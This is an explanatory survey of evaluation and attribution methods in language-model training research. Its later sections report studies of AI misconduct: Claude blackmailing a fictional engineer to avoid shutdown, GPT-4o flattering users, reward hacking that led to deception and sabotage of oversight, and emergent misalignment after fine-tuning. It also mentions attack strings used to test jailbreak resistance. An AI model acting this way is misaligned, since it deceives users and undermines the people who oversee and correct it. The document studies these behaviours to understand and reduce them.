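The 8.4 points combine luck in sampling the answers with luck in which problems the test contains. Suppose the model always solves 5 of the 30 problems, has a 40% chance of solving each of another 10, and never solves the other 15. It still averages 30%, but its scores on repeated runs of the same problems would have a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Averaging ten runs cuts this to 1.6 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which is 6.6 points when estimating how the model would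 do on other problems of the same kind.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each to measure how much the seed affects scores. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but their results for AIME 2024 mostly show standard deviations of 2 to 9 points. The 15 is probably closer to the full range between the lowest and highest scores. Running the same model on different computers also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

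They then retested published RL models built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaging ten runs. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested some of the same models with 32 runs. These are the AIME 2024 scores:

| | Originally reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
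|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Two groups independently retested Open-RS3 and found almost none of its gain, while DeepScaleR kept a clear gain. Retesting can also raise a score. Tu and colleagues measured 85.7% for an Nvidia model on AMC 2023, another competition test, compared with the 79.3% its developers had reported.

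Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that many of the improvements fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. That standard is too strict for averages of ten runs. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times its standard error from sampling, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But the gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points, so the larger gain may reflect the 2024 problems more than a general improvement in mathematics.

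Repeating a test on the same trained model doesn't show how much the result would change with another training run. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) introduces Cue-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. In the main run, it scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO at pass@1 on AIME, but with two other training seeds it scored 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. At pass@256 it scored higher with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so the evidence for that advantage is much stronger.

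### Weak baselines and unfair prompts

A method also looks more effective than it is when the starting model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared RL papers from 2025 and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or independent testers had. In some cases, the model scored lower after RL training than the starting model had in those other tests.

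*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the higher figure as the baseline, the gain from correct rewards falls by about half, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5. But this subtraction mixes two test setups, and the trained models might also have scored higher in the better setup. Because Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and didn't retest the trained models, their comparison shows only that the size of the gains is uncertain.

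Base models raise a further difficulty because their output may not be an attempt to answer the question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. A textbook may follow a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, and a base model that does the same is doing what it was trained to do. Marking this output as failed reasoning confuses not trying to answer correctly with being unable to, and RL or SFT can then raise the score merely by making the model try. Worked examples in the prompt and mid-training on questions with answers both reduce the problem.

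A model can also score higher by guessing more often. In a factual test by Tu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a version trained with RL to reason left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%, but the RL-trained version could still have given more correct answers in total because it attempted more questions.

### Practice at the test's kind of task

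Even when starting models are measured perfectly, they may differ in how much they have already been trained on the test task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With equal pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. This looked as if developers had learned to use computation better.

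The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant. Fine-tuning only some of the older models created a similar gap between those models and the other older ones, and fine-tuning all of them removed it.

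This differs from contamination, because a model can practise answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones in the test. Results on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, support the distinction. Newer models had no advantage when the test compared how probable each answer was as a continuation of the text, but they did have one when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. Familiarity with the format is a more natural explanation for that pattern than memorised questions.

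Two starting models with similar scores may have had very different preparation, so a training method can appear to work well on one because it supplies practice that the other already had. Giving both models the same practice first makes the comparison fairer, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend this as a default for benchmarks. However, the practice data can introduce its own bias. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce very different scores, and proposes a short round of RL without a training set instead.

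A benchmark is also a weaker test of RL when the model has trained on similar problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) found that models trained with RL on a benchmark's training problems scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test problems. The two sets are evidently so alike that a higher test score is little evidence of improvement on unfamiliar problems.

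### What a sound comparison reports

Researchers comparing methods should match the starting model, data and computation, or state how they differ. They should also say how many settings they tried for each method. Li used default settings for the DPO variants, which treats them alike but may leave some badly tuned.

Tu and colleagues ask that evaluations give both models the same number of attempts, use at least three seeds, report scores over a range of k and the number of unanswered questions, and include at least one test without signs of contamination. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME, sampling settings tuned for each model, and public prompts and outputs. The results for Li's 3-billion-parameter model show why strict and flexible scores should be reported together.

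Separate training runs matter as much as repeated tests. Given the variation Li found for plain DPO, detecting a true gain of 2 points 80% of the time takes about 20 training runs of each method, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 80. Few researchers can afford that many runs for large models, which will leave many claims of small improvements unsettled.

Larger gains can be confirmed with fewer runs. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compares GRPO with a new algorithm, CompPO, using five training seeds for each. CompPO finished at 61.4% on average and GRPO at 53.8%, and every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. If the algorithms were equally good, that would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The advantage also held at three learning rates. However, the GRPO runs used groups of only four attempts, which often contain no success to learn from, and the check with groups of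 eight was a single run. CompPO's advantage is therefore well established over GRPO with groups of four, but less certain over GRPO with larger groups.

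## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to the training that caused it?

Researchers who compare algorithms decide what to vary before training begins. An unwanted behaviour usually turns up in a finished model, and developers have to work backwards from it through many datasets, rewards and training stages. These are the main kinds of evidence they can find, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
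|---|---|
| Timing: the behaviour appeared after a change in training | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Correlation across checkpoints: the behaviour grew in successive saved versions of the model as a suspected cause took effect | Anything else that grew in step with it |
| Influence scores: a calculation links the behaviour to particular training examples | Whether the score measures influence or something that merely accompanies it |
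| Ablation: the behaviour fades when developers retrain without the suspected cause | Why the cause had this effect |

Without such evidence, a guess can be badly wrong, as when users blamed RLHF for the habits of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF. Even a successful ablation has limits, because a change to the data can work when the explanation that motivated it is wrong (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*).

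### Why Tülu 3 denied true inventions

Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he did not invent it. The Allen Institute has published all of Tülu 3's training data, so outsiders can look for the cause. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for several odd habits in *Chunky Post-Training*. The title refers to how developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, or chunks. Each set is meant to teach one behaviour, but the model also learns accidental patterns in it.

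Their tracing tool first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every response in the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. Given a bad answer, the tool picks the descriptions that best capture what went wrong and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses. It then counts the kinds of prompt those responses answered. If one kind is very common and fits the prompt that got the bad answer, it is the likely trigger.

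The false denials were traced to coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts used to teach the model to push back when a user is mistaken. About 250 of them are questions about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the answers correctly reject the premise. Tülu 3 had apparently learned to reject any question in that form.

To test this, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples and of added examples that answered questions about real inventions. The model denied fewer real inventions when it was trained on fewer examples about false inventions or more about real ones. Every version still rejected over 90% of false inventions, so the changes did little to weaken the intended behaviour. Leaving out the rest of coconot also made the model deny fewer real inventions, so the 250 examples weren't the only cause.

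Another ablation ruled out pretraining as the source of a stock phrase. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", which appears in over 100,000 of its fine-tuning examples. When the researchers removed the phrase from those examples and retrained the model, the new version never used it.

These ablations repeated only the SFT stage. In the published versions of Tülu 3, the later DPO and RL stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which. One habit was using sympy, a Python library, on problems that contained LaTeX, a typesetting code. In one mathematics training set, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of the responses use sympy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the output. Adding LaTeX commands to other problems increased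 its use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy, and RL that rewarded correct answers didn't remove the effect.

Commercial models have similar habits. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Only Anthropic could look for the cause in its training data.

### Scoring examples by their gradients

A search for similar text can miss examples that cause a behaviour without resembling it. Gradient methods look instead for examples that push the parameters in the same direction as the behaviour would. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g(t) the gradient on a target text t that shows the unwanted behaviour. A small training step on z, with learning rate η, changes the loss on t by about

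−η g(z) · g(t)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g(t) = (2, 1) and g(z) = (3, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6 − 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on z lowers the loss on the target by about 0.05, so the unwanted text becomes more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) gives −2 + 2 = 0 and has no effect on the target. Influence functions, an older method, also account for the curvature of the loss, but the full calculation is impractical for large language models.

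In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed for this kind of scoring by compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of the network. They scored all 939,343 Tülu 3 examples in about an hour on eight processors.

The researchers first tested the method on emergent misalignment, a known effect in which fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the harmful answers that the fine-tuned models gave. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance would give 50%). The scores therefore detect a real link, but for Qwen they would be a poor guide to any single example.

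Reddy and colleagues then scored the Tülu 3 data against 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the top 20% and trained three small models on the rest, with three random seeds each. To test the models' safety, they added strings of characters designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded:

| | All data | Without the 20% a language model judged least safe | Without the 20% with the highest gradient scores |
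|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Removing a random 20% of the examples also worked less well than choosing them by gradient score. This is good evidence that the removed examples, as a group, made the models easier to attack, and that their content didn't reveal this. It doesn't show which of the nearly 190,000 examples mattered. In one large mathematics set, the removed examples more often contained Python error messages. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns only suggestive, and didn't retrain the models with only those examples removed.

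Deleting the training documents that score highest for influence on a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and others, who scored pretraining documents for their influence on a small model's toxic output. Training without the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Training without the top half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores didn't separate toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson's group instead penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

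### Tracing a behaviour to rollouts

In RL, the model generates its own training text, so there is no fixed dataset from which to remove a rollout. This also complicates estimates of a whole stage's effect. In GRPO, a rollout's effect depends partly on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. Developers may not have kept the generated text.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient scores could find a cause known in advance. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Training began with ten SFT examples. During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the attempts earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good tracing method should pick out the attempts that earned the bonus.

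The bonus did have an effect. In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal retrained the model without the attempts that had earned the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen attempts instead made no difference.

About 40% of the attempts that gradient scores picked had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to "QZXBT", did about as well. GRPO can learn only when rewards within a group differ. The bonus made them differ, so the steps in which it was awarded tended to have larger gradients. The methods were therefore detecting when the model was learning, without showing which attempts it learned from. Among the early steps with any learning, every method did about as well as random choice.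 Nautiyal had stored one gradient per step at this stage, so the scores couldn't separate attempts from the same step.

The next test calculated a gradient for each attempt. The logs didn't contain the original text, so Nautiyal sampled new attempts from saved versions of the model. By then 82 to 93% of attempts contained "QZXBT", and those without it were unusual text for this model. Simply measuring how probable the model found each attempt therefore identified the ones with "QZXBT" at least as well as the gradients did. After correcting for this, Nautiyal compared the direction of each attempt's gradient with that of the behaviour, and also tried ranking by size alone. The table gives the chance that an attempt with "QZXBT" ranked above one without it:

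| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Someone who saw only the first run would conclude that direction is useless, while the second run alone would suggest that it is useful. In a new set of attempts sampled from the second run's model, the figure for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is too close to 0.5 to rule out chance. Even the strength of the habit varied between runs with identical settings. The models answered 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts with "QZXBT".

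Gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone were more consistent. In all three runs, they pointed in a similar direction to a target built from the model's real responses, so scoring short stretches of text may work better than scoring whole attempts. But a behaviour such as flattery has no single token to look for, and the experiment covered one small model and one algorithm.

### OpenAI on flattery and goblins

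Developers can see their own rewards, data and saved models, but their public accounts of unwanted behaviour often don't report retraining the model to test the suspected cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

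A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), names several possible causes. The update changed the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

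Going back to the older model showed that the update as a whole was responsible, but it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Any of them could still have contributed, because the flattery may have come from an interaction between changes. A better test would be to retrain the combined model several times, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI reported no such runs, so the ratings are a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

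OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more thorough investigation of a smaller problem. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that its use was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

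This makes a general internet trend an unlikely cause. But it doesn't show whether the habit came from training or the system prompt, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore compared attempts at the same tasks during RL. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, attempts with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to receive a higher reward for the Nerdy style than attempts without them. As training went on, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The prompt alone can't explain that, so the habit must have entered the parameters, which could happen without the model seeking reward.

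OpenAI suspects the habit then spread through SFT on the models' own outputs. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but used the words even more than GPT-5.4. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin mentions is a correlation across checkpoints and a direct examination of what the reward favoured. Together, these are much stronger evidence than timing. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but it didn't report a run that changed only the reward. Goblin mentions fell in March 2026 because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which is a runtime change and doesn't test the effect of training.

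### Why did Claude blackmail people?

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes in Claude 4:

- Alignment training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
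- Safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail test had the model acting on its own with tools. The researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. To test this, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the safety training but kept the users' messages the same. The model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools in training.

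Other experiments changed the model's predictions about how AIs behave. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before SFT, and it behaved better than a model trained without them. In a larger version, which also used documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

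To check whether RL caused the problem, Kutasov and colleagues used it to train four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on the documents about Claude's principles. The benefits of the documents lasted through RL, and the version that hadn't been trained on them also improved. The researchers conclude that neither alignment training nor other training caused the problem.

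This is reasonable evidence about alignment training but weak evidence about capabilities training, because the RL used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful. A direct test would be to train a model like Claude 4 without capabilities RL, or to add capabilities RL to one of the four versions. The experiments with stories have a similar limitation. They show that changing the model's expectations helps, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Pretraining a model without stories about rebellious AIs would be closer to an ablation, but Kutasov and colleagues report no such run.

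Their ablations of the remedy are more conclusive. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the difference came from how the answers were written.

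### Same questions, different answers

Emergent misalignment makes it easier to separate the effects of data and method, because researchers can keep the questions the same and change only the answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code. The models began to give toxic answers to general questions. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore weren't enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter.

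In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after SFT on either kind of wrong answer, but not after SFT on correct ones. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The questions and the training method were the same throughout, so the wrong answers must have caused the misalignment.

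The researchers then used RL on o3-mini, a reasoning model. One grader rewarded accurate responses on code and three kinds of advice, and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccurate responses became increasingly misaligned. Scoring each response was therefore enough to produce emergent misalignment, without SFT or imitating text from a model that was told to give bad answers.

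The method still made a difference. Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on versions of the models without safety training. Under RL, these versions became much more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, while under SFT the two differed little. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it generates the text it is trained on. They used GPT-4o for SFT and o3-mini for RL, so we can't tell from their results which method causes more misalignment.

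Studies disagree on whether reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, leads to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that it led to more deception and sabotage of oversight on real coding tasks, but not to broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers as one in which reward hacking in production RL did produce emergent misalignment. Definitions may explain some of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as broad misalignment.

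The same data can also have very different effects on different models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with one recipe. For 12 of the datasets they also trained on the same prompts with good answers. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

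For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average was close to zero after training on good answers, while after training on bad ones it ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

Only part of this range reflects how easily the models pick up bad behaviour. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The recipe used LoRA, which changed the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, and full fine-tuning might have had more effect. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

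Other replications have also had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In another study, insecure code presented as educational caused less misalignment than ordinary insecure code but more than no fine-tuning, so the contrast in the original experiment may be a matter of degree. In a further study, models pretrained on each of four versions of the data became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

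The choice of test questions can hide the effect altogether. Many studies use eight questions from the original experiment. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code and then asked them these questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. On the researchers' own tests, the same models had shifted by 0.18 towards discrimination.
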